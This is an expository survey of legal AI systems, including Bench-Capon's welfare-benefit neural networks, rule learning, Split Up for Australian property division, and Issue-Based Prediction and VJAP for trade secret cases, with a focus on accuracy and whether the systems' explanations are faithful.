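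A program can ignore a condition and still score so well if few claimants fail that condition alone. Suppose, for example, that each of the six conditions fails for half of all claimants, independently of the others. The chance that a claimant fails one given condition and meets the other five is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A program that ignores this condition is wrong only about those claimants, so it loses about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

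In that imaginary population only one claimant in 64 is eligible, so a program that refused everybody would do equally well. That would not work on Bench-Capon's data, where half the claimants were eligible, but his own arithmetic gives a similar result. Suppose a network has learned four conditions and ignores age and distance. It correctly refuses the 800 claimants who were designed to fail one of the four. Of the 400 designed to fail on age or distance, it wrongly accepts only those who happen to meet the other four conditions. If each condition is met independently with probability 1/2, that is 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 people. The network therefore makes 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of just under 99%.

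Bench-Capon checked this account with new test cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

He also retrained the networks on cases of this kind. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two scored about 98% on the single-failure test and responded to age and distance much more sensibly, though they still classified women as qualifying at 45 and men at 50. But they scored 99.25% and 99.00% on the original test, practically the same as before. No one could have used those scores alone to tell the networks that ignored two conditions from the ones that had roughly learned them.

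Bench-Capon reports that the weights also failed to show that the claimant's sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts. He had more success training a network to produce the facts from the outcome. For an eligible claimant, an output near 0.5 means that the fact can take either value, and one near 0 or 1 means that it matters. The outputs for marriage to the patient (0.995) and absence from the UK (0.016) showed that both were clearly important, but two irrelevant facts still ranked above sex. Distance (0.56) and the type of patient (0.41) seemed to matter little, because an eligible claimant may live near the hospital or far from it, and distance matters only in combination with the type of patient.

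Bench-Capon thought that people mostly claim benefits when they have some chance of succeeding. He reasoned that a real benefits office's refusals might therefore depend on one or two conditions, and that a network trained on them would learn better reasons. But this argument assumes that claimants understand the rules, and he did not consider it conclusive.

### Repeating the test with modern networks

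A 1993 network trained on 2,400 cases is easy to criticize. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2022) repeated the experiment with current software and also with 50,000 training cases. They generated new data, trained and tested each network 50 times, and averaged the results. For each of the two difficult conditions, they also built a separate test in which the claimant meets all the other conditions, so the answer depends on that one alone. The table gives their results for networks with one hidden layer. In the "mixed" cases, as in Bench-Capon's original ones, an ineligible claimant may fail several conditions.

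| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age and sex only | Distance and patient type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

With 2,400 mixed cases, the networks did no better than chance on distance. On age they did worse than a program that refuses everyone, which would score 57.5% on that test. They also made errors on the other four conditions. A network that had mastered those four would have scored 83% on the single-failure test, but these networks scored 72.4%, which means they caught fewer than half of the ineligible claimants.

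Training on twenty times as many mixed cases helped the networks only a little. The ineligible claimants in those cases failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average, so learning all six would have improved the networks' results only slightly. The networks learned both of the difficult conditions better from 2,400 single-failure cases, in which ineligible claimants failed only one condition, than from 50,000 mixed ones. But putting together single-failure cases requires already knowing the conditions, and a network was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

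Steging and colleagues also tried a real rule, the part of the Dutch civil code on when a person must pay for damage they have caused. They reduced it to ten yes/no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, enough to cover practically every possible case, were perfect or very nearly perfect. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of the possible cases, still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test.

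Under the code, a person has to pay only if the act is imputable to them, whether through their own fault, by law or by common opinion. Steging and colleagues tested this condition separately and report that a network trained on the smaller set was wrong in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. That figure seems inconsistent with the 91.45% accuracy they give for the same network on the same test, which implies an error rate of about 68% in those cases. By either figure, the network wrongly classified most of these people as liable.

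Researchers now have better tools for examining networks than Bench-Capon did. In a further paper on the benefit data, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried two popular ones, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input facts. SHAP revealed the problem in a network trained on 2,400 mixed cases. Its list of the 20 most influential facts omitted sex and type of patient, and distance ranked among the irrelevant facts.

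With 50,000 mixed cases the result was more worrying. SHAP now gave distance and type of patient a high influence, as it should for a network that has learned the rule, but this network used those facts wrongly and was right only 64% of the time when they decided the claim. A claimant who saw SHAP's list would have good reason to think that the program had applied the law.

Steging and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the way programmers test software one component at a time. Once a network is accurate enough to justify the effort, an expert writes test cases that isolate each legal condition, and the network has to pass them all. This method suits statutes that list their conditions, but it is much less useful where nobody can state the rule exactly.

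### Rules learned with an expert's reasons

A program can also learn if-then rules from examples. Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, did this with 2,400 claims for the invented benefit. They used 70% of the claims for learning and the rest for testing, and a standard rule-learning program called CN2 produced six rules:

- Refuse if capital is above 2,900.
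- Refuse if the claimant is 59 or younger.
- Refuse if the claimant is absent from the UK.
- Refuse if the claimant is not the patient's spouse.
- Refuse if contributions are missing for both year 2 and year 4.
- Refuse if the claimant is older than 89.

These rules were 99% accurate, although they leave out the distance condition and most of the contributions condition, and the last rule makes no sense. CN2 therefore failed in the same way as the networks, but a benefits lawyer could find the mistakes in its rules in about a minute. A 90-year-old woman whose husband is in hospital would learn that the program had refused her for being too old, and could object.

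Možina and colleagues then let an expert correct the program, using a method they call argument-based machine learning. The program finds the training case it most often gets wrong, and the expert explains the decision in that case, for example "refused because the patient is staying in the hospital and the claimant lives too far away". The program must then learn at least one rule that contains all of those reasons and covers the case. It may add further conditions, but it can't replace the expert's reasons with others that happen to fit. Then it looks for the next most troublesome case.

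After seven explanations, the program found no more problematic cases. It now had 11 rules and misclassified one of the 720 test cases. Two rules about distance had replaced the rule about people over 89, with a limit of 735 instead of the 750 used in the data. The contributions condition was still only approximate. A claimant fails it if contributions are missing for any two of the five years, which takes ten separate rules to express. The program had found two of these exactly, along with three narrower versions. Možina and colleagues point out that neural networks have an advantage here because they can add up the years.

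The program also could not learn that men qualify later than women, because every man between 60 and 65 in the training data was ineligible for some other reason as well. Only someone who already knows the law could tell that the rules omit this difference.

The expert's contribution was small, but it presumably came from Bench-Capon, the only co-author who knew the true rule during the experiment. In practice the explanations would come from the reasons officials give for their decisions, which could be mistaken. Možina and colleagues tested the method with unreliable decisions by replacing a share of the training results with coin tosses, but they kept the explanations free of errors. With 20% of the results replaced, accuracy was 92.0% with the expert's explanations and 88.7% without. Half of the coin tosses give the right answer anyway, so only about one decision in ten was wrong. They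 cite research suggesting that real benefits offices get at least 20% of cases wrong. The nearest equivalent in their experiment is 40% coin tosses, where the explanations improved accuracy by less, from 83.3% to 85.0%.

The invented benefit has become a standard test. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) describes a case-based method that does about as well on it as decision trees. In *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text* (December 2025), Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues had a language model turn the facts of each claim into a written description. They trained neural networks to extract the facts from these descriptions and used a separate program to learn rules with exceptions from the extracted facts. On the benefit claims, this combination came within 5% of the best purely neural classifier.

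The program's rules are readable in principle, but Vasileiadis and colleagues admit that they can be long and hard to follow. For the Dutch damages rule, which has only ten facts, the program produced at least 29 exceptions, one of them with eight conditions. A small example in the paper is easier to read. One of its rules requires a person to pay for certain damage unless they caused it, which any lawyer would immediately recognize as the reverse of the law.

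### Split Up: small networks inside a legal argument

Bench-Capon could check his networks against a known rule, but many areas of law have no such rule. Under Australia's Family Law Act of 1975, a judge who divides a divorcing couple's property must consider a list of factors, but the Act does not specify how much each should count. Two judges can therefore agree on all the facts and lawfully reach different results. According to Zeleznikow, judges in practice choose among about 13 possible divisions.

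Andrew Stranieri and John Zeleznikow built Split Up in the 1990s to predict how courts divide property between spouses. It works out which assets are available to divide and then what percentage each spouse will get. Family law experts identified 94 variables that bear on the percentage. Stranieri and Zeleznikow (2000), in *Knowledge Discovery for Decision Support in Law*, explain why they could not use one large network. By the usual rules of thumb, it would have needed tens of thousands of cases, and they had 103. Many of those were also missing values, since a childless marriage has none for the variables about children.

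The developers solved this by breaking the prediction into 35 smaller ones. The program predicts the final percentage from what each spouse contributed in the past, what each will need in the future, and how wealthy the couple is. It predicts past contributions from direct contributions, indirect contributions, work in the home and the length of the marriage. The length of the marriage in turn depends on the years the couple were married and the years they lived together without marrying. Twenty of the 35 predictions involved enough discretion to need machine learning, so the developers used small neural networks for them. Experts supplied rules for the other 15.

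Each step has the form of an argument as described by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in 1958. The claim is what the argument asserts, and the data are the facts it rests on. A warrant is the reason why the claim follows from the data, and the backing is the authority behind the warrant, such as a statute or precedent. Zeleznikow (2005), in *Using Toulmin Argumentation to develop an Online Dispute Resolution Environment*, sets out the top step in this form:

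| Part of the argument | Content in Split Up |
|---|---|
| Claim | The husband is likely to receive a certain percentage of the assets |
| Data | His contributions and resources relative to the wife's, and the wealth of the marriage |
| Warrant for using these data | Statute and precedent make them relevant |
| Backing | Sections 79(4) and 75(2) of the Act, and cases such as *Lee Steere* and *Brown* |
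| Warrant for the inference | A neural network trained on appropriate examples produced the percentage |
| Backing | 103 unreported cases, and studies of the training method |

The network produces only the number, not the reasons for it. A husband who asks the program why he will probably get 40% can learn that he contributed less than his wife and that the Act makes contributions relevant. He can then ask why the program rated his contributions so low, and keep asking until he reaches facts about his own marriage.

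The evidence on Split Up's accuracy is thin. Stranieri and Zeleznikow compared its predictions with written judgments, and with the opinions of eight lawyers on the same three cases. They conclude that it performed well and that users accepted it, but their 2000 paper gives no accuracy figure. Its conclusions were sometimes "quite at odds" with those of the lawyers, which Stranieri and Zeleznikow attribute mainly to the small number of training cases. Judges and registrars also tried the system, according to *Split Up* (Zeleznikow and Stranieri, 2013).

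The developers had also removed decisions from the training data when experts considered them mistaken. This is reasonable for a program meant to advise on good practice, but riskier for one meant to predict what judges will do, because other judges may make the same mistakes.

### Is Split Up's explanation faithful?

Zeleznikow acknowledges that Split Up generates its explanations independently of the process that reaches its conclusions. He defends this by citing the legal realists' view that judges, too, may find their reasons after deciding. But the need for a legal ground limits what a judge can decide, while Split Up's legal reasons do not affect its percentages.

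Even so, the explanation is partly faithful. The program calculates the percentage only from contributions, needs and wealth, so if the explanation says the husband's contributions were rated low, that rating was used in the calculation. A classifier with a separate program to write its reasons, like the imaginary one in the deposit dispute, doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons were used in the prediction at all.

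The explanation leaves out how the network weighed the three things against each other, which is most of what needs explaining in a discretionary area of law. "A network trained on appropriate examples" would justify 40% and 60% equally well. If someone replaced the top network's weights with random numbers, the percentage would change but the stated reasons for it would not. The network might even ignore the couple's wealth, as Bench-Capon's networks ignored distance, and the explanation would still cite the statute that makes wealth relevant.

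The networks are at least small enough to make this easy to check. If each of the three inputs had five possible levels, for instance, there would be only 125 combinations, and a family lawyer could read through all the resulting percentages in an afternoon. Stranieri and Zeleznikow list evaluation methods that include asking experts to assess the program's knowledge and problem-solving strategy, but none specifically tests whether each network uses its inputs as the explanation implies.

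Split Up also omits modality and rebuttal from Toulmin's scheme. Modality expresses how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal is an exception that would defeat it. Zeleznikow acknowledges that both matter in legal disputes, but the developers thought them too difficult to program to be worth including. A wife preparing for a hearing could find and dispute the step where the program undervalued her work in the home, which a percentage alone would not let her do, but she would not learn what her husband's lawyer was likely to argue in reply.

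The same research group later applied the method to other areas of law, including copyright and eligibility for legal aid. For refugee status applications, the researchers set out 200 arguments but used no neural networks or other automatic inference, because they considered the subject too politically sensitive. Members of Australia's Refugee Review Tribunal would draw the conclusions themselves, and the program would help them write up their reasons.

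## Issue-Based Prediction in trade secret cases

Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley presented in 2003, predicts the outcomes of trade secret cases. The user describes a case with CATO's factors. IBP then works out which side is favored on each legal issue and combines the results into a prediction. Its explanation is a record of these steps, whereas Split Up could show a husband which facts went into his percentage but not how its networks had weighed them.

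### The logical model

CATO kept its five issues in separate hierarchies, which was fine for a program that only had to argue. To get a single outcome, Brüninghaus and Ashley linked the issues with a logical model taken from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that many courts have adopted. In Bench-Capon's account of the model, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret (the first bracket below) and that the defendant misappropriated it (the second):

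plaintiff wins = (valuable AND kept secret) AND (improper means OR (used AND confidential relationship))

The five terms on the right are the model's lowest-level issues, and the factors attach to them. Grabmair (2016), in *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes*, lists the factors for each issue, including these:

| Issue | A factor for the plaintiff | A factor for the defendant |
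|---|---|---|
| Was the information valuable? | Unique product | Competitors already knew the information |
| Did the plaintiff keep it secret? | Security measures | No security measures |
| Did the defendant use it? | Identical products | Defendant developed the information independently |
| Was there a confidential relationship? | Defendant agreed not to disclose | Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations |
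| Did the defendant use improper means? | Defendant bribed an employee | Defendant reverse-engineered the product |

Some factors count towards two issues. An agreement not to disclose, for example, is evidence both of a confidential relationship and of the plaintiff's efforts to keep the secret.

Lawyers can disagree with IBP's model of trade secret law. Grabmair reads the Restatement as always requiring the defendant to have used the information, even if the defendant obtained it by improper means. A competitor who bribes an employee for a formula but never uses it would be liable under IBP's model but not under Grabmair's reading. Lawyers can find this difference without running the program because the rule is written down.

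Most cases have no factors on some of the issues, so the program uses defaults. Grabmair explains that if no factors bear on value, secrecy or use, the program treats the defendant as having conceded that issue. If only one of the other two issues, confidential relationship and improper means, has no factors, the plaintiff loses that issue because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. If both have none, the program treats the wrongdoing as undisputed and the case as a dispute over whether a secret existed.

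### How IBP decides an issue

For each issue that the facts raise, IBP goes through these steps:

1. If all the factors on the issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
2. If the factors conflict, IBP retrieves the decided cases that share all of them. If one side won every such case, it wins the issue.
3. If the results are mixed, IBP adopts the hypothesis that the side with the majority should win, and tries to explain away each counterexample. If it can, that side wins the issue. If even one counterexample remains, IBP abstains on the issue.
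4. If no decided case shares all the factors, IBP broadens the search by leaving out a factor and tests the cases it then finds. If that fails too, it abstains.

*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to a later open-source version called openlcbr, describes the broadening step in more detail. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures and had a nondisclosure agreement, but also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and no precedent combines all three facts. The program searches for cases with the disclosure and only one of the plaintiff's two strengths, with a separate search for each strength. If plaintiffs won with the agreement alone and with the security measures alone, a plaintiff who has both should win too. The program predicts a win for the plaintiff only if every search favors the plaintiff.

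IBP then puts the results into the logical model. The plaintiff has to win on both value and secrecy, so losing on either one loses the case, even if IBP has abstained on the other.

### Explaining away a counterexample

IBP's records contain each case's factors and its overall winner, but not who won each issue. This gap matters more when the defendant won, because under the logical model a winning plaintiff must have won on both value and secrecy, while a winning defendant may have won on only one. When IBP is analyzing secrecy and retrieves a case that the defendant won, the court in that case may have thought that the plaintiff's security was excellent and ruled against it because the information was worthless.

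IBP can set aside a conflicting precedent that contains a knockout factor, a fact so damaging that it probably decided the case by itself. The factor has to concern a different issue and be absent from the new dispute. Suppose a precedent matches the new case on every secrecy factor, but competitors in the earlier case already knew the information. The defendant probably won for that reason, so the precedent is weak evidence about secrecy.

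*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes CATO's stricter notion of a counterexample, which must be at least as on point as the case it answers. IBP's counterexamples need to match the new dispute only on the factors for one issue. Because they can differ from it in every other respect, IBP needs a way to discard some of them.

Grabmair names four knockout factors, all favouring the defendant: the plaintiff took no security measures, the plaintiff waived confidentiality, the plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum, and competitors already knew the information. This makes sense given the asymmetry above, since only defendants' wins may have come from another issue.

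The official definition of a knockout factor, as Bench-Capon quotes it, is harder to make sense of. The factor represents behaviour that trade secret law typically forbids or encourages, and when it is present, the favoured side's probability of winning must be "at least 80% greater than the baseline", where the baseline is how often that side wins overall.

In the definition, "80% greater" must mean 1.8 times the baseline. If it meant 80 percentage points, no side that wins more than 20% of all cases could have a knockout factor, which would rule out both sides in this collection. Even at 1.8 times the baseline, a side that wins more than about 56% (1/1.8) of all cases cannot have a knockout factor, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Plaintiffs won 74 of the 121 cases in Grabmair's experiment, or 61%. On that baseline their threshold is 110%, so even a fact that guaranteed victory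 for the plaintiff would not qualify. For defendants, who won 39%, the threshold is 70%.

Some of the four factors clear that threshold easily. In Grabmair's chronological list of cases, which gives the factors and winner of each, defendants won all of the first nine cases in which competitors knew the information. They also won 12 of the first 14 involving disclosure in a public forum, and 12 of the first 14 in which the plaintiff took no security measures.

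IBP also has weak factors, for which the favoured side's chance of winning is less than 20% above its baseline. An issue with only weak factors does not count as raised. If the 20% is again read as a ratio, a defendant factor in Grabmair's collection would be weak if defendants won less than about 47% of the cases that have it. On his figures, disclosing secrets to outsiders would be a weak factor. It is supposed to favour the defendant, but defendants won only seven of the first 22 cases that have it, or 32%, which is below their overall rate.

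Many of the plaintiffs who disclosed information to outsiders had made them promise confidentiality, which is a separate factor in the plaintiffs' favour, so these cases don't show that disclosure itself helps plaintiffs. They do show why IBP could not simply assume that each factor favours the side it is expected to favour. In *Al-Laboratories*, the plaintiff's disclosure was the only fact about secrecy, and the plaintiff still won. If IBP treats disclosure as a weak factor, it decides the secrecy issue for the plaintiff by default.

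### MBL v. Diekman

One of IBP's published examples is *MBL v. Diekman*, an Illinois case from 1983. Three factors favoured the plaintiff: it had taken security measures, and the defendant had agreed not to disclose the information and not to compete. Three favoured the defendant: the nondisclosure agreement did not specify which information was confidential, the plaintiff had told outsiders, and competitors knew the information.

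The table shows what follows for each issue under the factor assignments that Grabmair gives for IBP.

| Issue | Factors in *MBL* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Competitors knew (defendant) | Defendant |
| Kept secret | Agreed not to disclose (plaintiff), security measures (plaintiff), told outsiders (defendant) | IBP abstained |
| Confidential relationship | Agreed not to disclose (plaintiff), agreed not to compete (plaintiff) | Plaintiff |
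| Used | None | Plaintiff, by default |
| Improper means | None | Not raised |

Secrecy was the only issue with conflicting factors. IBP retrieved four cases with the same three secrecy factors. Plaintiffs had won three of these cases, so its hypothesis was that the plaintiff should win the issue. IBP could not explain away the fourth case, so it abstained.

Grabmair's list suggests that the case was *CMI*. The defendant won *CMI*, which shares all three factors with *MBL*, as do *Boeing* and *FMC*, which plaintiffs won. *CMI* has two knockout factors, but neither seems to have been usable. Competitors knew the information in both *CMI* and *MBL*, so this does not distinguish the two cases. The plaintiff in *CMI* had also disclosed its information in a public forum, but IBP's output for another case treats public disclosure as relevant to secrecy, so that fact would not show that the court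 had decided *CMI* on some other issue.

The abstention did not affect the prediction. The only factor on value favoured the defendant, and information must be valuable to be a trade secret. IBP correctly predicted a win for the defendant.

### The four tests applied to IBP's output

A trade secret lawyer would recognise nearly everything in this explanation. The issues come from the Restatement, the factors describe facts that courts discuss, and the precedents are real. The original output uses codes such as "F20(D)" instead of sentences, but that is easy to fix. The explanation also has the gap that Mumford and colleagues found in factor-based explanations generally. MBL's lawyer would learn that competitors knew the information, but not how many competitors, how much they knew, or why that was enough.

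The explanation is also faithful, because IBP reports the same steps that produce the prediction. Someone who doubts it can delete "competitors knew the information" from the file and run the program again. IBP then decides the issue of value for the plaintiff by default. If it can now explain away *CMI*, it predicts a win for the plaintiff, and if not, it abstains on the whole case. Either way, removing the stated reason also removes the predicted defence win. Bench-Capon's welfare networks failed this kind of check on age and distance.

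An explanation that accurately reports how IBP reached its prediction can still contain bad legal reasoning. Grabmair reprints IBP's output for *Dynamics Research v. Analytic Sciences*, a 1980 Massachusetts case in which the plaintiff had a unique product but had disclosed its information in a public forum. On whether the information was valuable, IBP found only one precedent with both factors, *National Rejectors*, which the defendant had won, and it reported a "clear outcome" for the defendant.

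The plaintiff in *National Rejectors* had taken no security measures, a knockout factor that concerns secrecy rather than value and was absent from *Dynamics*. IBP could have dismissed *National Rejectors* on this ground if it had been a counterexample, but accepted it without this check because it was the only case supporting the hypothesis. The program applies much stricter tests to cases that contradict a majority than to those that form it. This did no harm in *Dynamics*, because four precedents, all won by defendants, also supported the defendant on the issue of secrecy.

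IBP shows the other side's best case reasonably well. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2006), in *Computer Models for Legal Prediction*, say that it shows users the counterexamples even when it explains them away, and that it builds arguments on them. In *MBL*, both parties could have used the retrieved cases to argue about secrecy. However, the program retrieves cases only for issues on which the factors conflict. Only one factor bore on value, the issue that decided the prediction, so the program retrieved no precedent on it for either side. The output therefore does not show whether anyone had ever won after competitors learned the information, which is what the plaintiff most needed to know.

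The plaintiff could still contest the prediction by producing evidence that competitors did not know the process, or that the product was unique. Either would turn value into a contested issue. The output also shows what the program left out. In *Dynamics*, IBP lists the vague nondisclosure agreement among the facts that favour the defendant, but the agreement's vagueness does not appear under any issue and had no effect. A defence lawyer could quickly spot the omission and argue that it matters.

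### How accurate was it?

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 cases with the leave-one-out method. It predicted 170 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstained in one. They compared it with versions of HYPO and CATO they had adapted for prediction, and with several standard learning programs, including Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each factor as independent evidence and combines their probabilities. The following figures come from Bench-Capon's reprint of the results.

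| Program | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| HYPO, tossing a coin instead of abstaining | 152 | 34 | 0 | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% | 93.4% |

HYPO's predictions were slightly more accurate than IBP's, but it made only 136 of them, whereas IBP made a prediction in almost every case.

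Bench-Capon also gives figures for a slightly different set of 184 cases. IBP scored 91.8%, a program that learns if-then rules scored 88%, and CATO scored about 77%, with 22 abstentions. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classification also did worse than IBP. As Bench-Capon points out, this is a harsh way to score HYPO and CATO, because their designers never meant them to predict.

The most informative comparison is with incomplete versions of IBP. One had the logical model but no cases, and another had the cases but no issues. The full program beat both, which suggests that the rules and the precedents both helped. It is difficult to say how much each helped, because two rows of Bench-Capon's table do not add up to 186 cases. The version without cases has 99 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 38 abstentions, a total of 152, and its printed accuracy of 72.6% does not follow from either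 total. The row for CATO adds up to 193. The ranking is probably sound, but those two rows are not reliable enough for anything more precise.

This comparison does not seem to have included a neural network. Bench-Capon mentions his own network alongside these results, but its score of over 98% was for the invented welfare benefit. IBP's results are therefore no evidence that a case-based program predicts trade secret cases better than a neural network would.

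### A second attempt at the same test

IBP beat Naive Bayes by nine cases, but that lead has not held up well. Grabmair, Ashley's doctoral student, rebuilt the program from its published descriptions and tested it on 185 of the cases. His version scored 85.4%, below the 86.6% that Naive Bayes had scored in the original test. He could not establish exactly which factors the original had attached to which issues. Those assignments matter because accuracy fell to 79% when he used his own version of the model.

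The published accounts disagree on how IBP assigned factors to issues. For example, Grabmair lists "the employee was the sole developer" under the issue of use, while Bench-Capon says that IBP did not use this factor at all. The six-point difference between two reasonable ways of assigning factors is larger than IBP's original lead, though the original program may well have scored 91% and the rebuilt one may contain mistakes.

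In 64 of the 185 cases, every factor favoured the same side, so predicting the winner did not require weighing arguments. Grabmair removed these and ran the programs on the remaining 121. He used leave-one-out testing and five-fold cross-validation, which predicts each fifth of the cases from the other four-fifths.

| Program | Leave-one-out | Five-part test |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |
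| Rebuilt IBP | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| Always predicting the plaintiff | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Rebuilt IBP without explaining away | 58.7% | 56.2% |

IBP loses the most accuracy when fewer cases are available, because it relies on precedents that match exactly. In five-fold cross-validation it had about 97 cases to search instead of 120, and its accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Naive Bayes needs only a rough estimate of how each factor relates to the outcome, so its accuracy did not fall with fewer cases.

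Without knockout factors, IBP does worse than always predicting a win for the plaintiff, as the last row of the table shows. Part of the drop is probably due to abstentions, since this version abstains whenever the retrieved cases disagree. Even so, 27 of the 98 correct predictions in the leave-one-out test depend on explaining away, which relies on four factors that people chose.

The developers used their knowledge of the whole collection to choose the knockout factors, including the cases IBP then had to predict, which weakens the test a little. Partly for this reason, Grabmair included the version without explaining away. The advantage is probably small for these four factors, since removing a single case would hardly have changed anyone's view that public disclosure ruins a trade secret claim. But Naive Bayes had no such advantage, because it learned only from the other cases.

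### Factors coded with hindsight

A more serious objection to every program in these tests is that the people who coded the factors worked from written judgments and could see who had won.

A judge who rules for the defendant has to justify the ruling and will usually write most about the facts that support it. A coder reading *MBL* finds a statement that competitors knew the information and records the corresponding factor. The parties presumably disputed this before the trial. When MBL's lawyer was deciding whether to sue, the client might have insisted that nobody else knew the process, while the defendant said everybody did. IBP's prediction would have depended on whom the lawyer believed.

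The defaults add to the problem. If a judgment does not mention whether the defendant used the information, it is sensible to assume that nobody disputed the point, because the judge would otherwise have addressed it. But a new client may not have mentioned it only because the lawyer has not asked yet. Grabmair notes that this assumption came from experience with the collection, and that the coders did not have it in mind when they described the cases.

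An accuracy of 91%, or 85%, therefore measures how well the winner can be predicted from the facts the court found. It is not the accuracy a lawyer could expect before trial. Measuring that would require coding the factors from the parties' first documents without knowing the result. Ashley and Brüninghaus say that the limits of such predictions make it risky to use them to estimate settlement values.

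Hindsight affects the comparison between programs less, because Naive Bayes and the decision trees used the same coded facts as IBP. It also matters less when IBP is used to explain outcomes, because a lawyer can enter the facts as the client describes them, then as the opponent does, and see which disputed fact changes the result.

The researchers selected cases to cover all the issues and factors, so the collection is not a random sample of trade secret disputes. Grabmair declined to run significance tests partly for this reason. Leave-one-out testing also let IBP cite decisions made after the case it was predicting. All the cases come from one field of American law.

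*Issue-Based Prediction Basics* suggests that the method might also work in other areas where the law is fairly settled and depends on an open list of factors, and where the user knows the facts. It should suit the question of whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor, but it is a poor fit for whether a killer had the intent required for first-degree murder, because usually only the accused knows that. The guide reports that the open-source version, using its demonstration collection, is about as accurate as the original IBP but predicts an outcome in a smaller share of cases. The collection has only 28 cases, so this result illustrates the method more than it tests it.

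### AGATHA and ANGELIC

Other researchers tried to predict the same kind of case without IBP's hand-picked knockout factors. One approach was to have a program work out a theory of the law from the cases. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2005), such a theory contains cases, factors, rules that link factors to a winner, and preferences between the rules. It also contains preferences between values, the social purposes that the rules serve. For example, ruling for a plaintiff who took security measures encourages people to take reasonable steps to protect their own interests.

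Suppose a defendant won a case in which the plaintiff had taken security measures but disclosed the information publicly. The theory then ranks the rule about public disclosure above the one about security measures, and the value behind the first rule above the value behind the second. It can apply this ranking of values to other pairs of factors that promote the same two values, even if no court has weighed those factors against each other.

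Chorley and Bench-Capon built an editor called CATE for writing these theories by hand. It turns a finished theory into a program, so the preferences a user reads are the ones that produce the predictions. CATE allows preferences that no case supports, but it labels each preference between rules to show whether it came from a case, a value or neither, and a lawyer challenging a theory would start with those that came from neither.

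AGATHA, a later program, built the theories automatically by searching through possible ones. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 30 of 32 trade secret cases with an exhaustive search and 29 with a faster one.

ANGELIC relies more on rules than Issue-Based Prediction does. It is a method for writing down what a body of case law has established, and *Explaining Legal Decisions Using IRAC* notes that it keeps CATO's hierarchy of issues and factors. For each level of the hierarchy, the developers write the conditions under which an issue or abstract factor is present, so the program does not need to retrieve precedents. Bench-Capon lists four versions for trade secrets, which were right in 25, 29, 31 and 31 of 32 cases.

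Both programs used only 32 cases because other researchers did not have access to most of IBP's coded cases. Each case counts for about three percentage points, so scores of 91% and 97% differ by only two cases. Even if the 32 cases were a random sample, 29 correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 97%. The results show that theories and written rules can account for the decided cases about as well as IBP can, but 32 cases are too few to show that any of the three is better. If ANGELIC's developers used the errors of one version to improve the next, the later scores also do not measure how well the program would do on unfamiliar cases.

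### VJAP: arguments with learned weights

Grabmair's program, VJAP, also uses values, but learns how much each factor matters. Its four values are protecting the plaintiff's property, protecting confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. Each factor affects one or more of them. For example, a unique product makes the plaintiff's property interest more legitimate, while disclosure in a public forum waives it.

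VJAP builds a network of arguments for and against the plaintiff on each issue, using the logical model and analogies to precedents. Each effect of a factor on a value has a weight between 0 and 1, and there are 55 weights in total. The program uses these weights to calculate its confidence in each argument and passes the results up the network. It predicts a win for the plaintiff if the final figure is above 0.5. To find good weights, it starts with random ones, changes one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that improve its predictions on the training cases.

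Unlike IBP, VJAP can offset weakness on one issue with strength on another. In *ILG Industries*, it generates the argument for the plaintiff that the information was so valuable that the court should accept a lower standard of secrecy. The supporting precedent is *Allen*, where the plaintiff had a unique and valuable product and won despite taking no security measures.

On the 121 contested cases, the full VJAP program scored 79.3% in leave-one-out testing. A version that could cite only earlier precedents scored 84.3%, the same as Naive Bayes, although it had learned its weights from later cases too. When Grabmair stopped VJAP from trading one issue off against another, accuracy fell to 69.4%. He takes this, together with IBP's poor results without explaining away, as strong evidence that courts do not decide the requirements of a legal rule in isolation. He may be right, but the same pattern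 could appear even if courts did decide them in isolation, because both programs learn about issues from cases in which only the overall winner is known. Some of the cases they use as precedents on secrecy were therefore decided on other issues.

Grabmair also tried a version of VJAP with no legal rules, issues or precedents. It added up the weighted effects for each side and predicted that the side with the larger total would win. Its accuracy was 80.2%, slightly higher than the full program's. So VJAP did not need the legal structure to predict accurately, at least on these cases. But the structure reduced accuracy only slightly, and it allowed VJAP to write a legal argument for each prediction.

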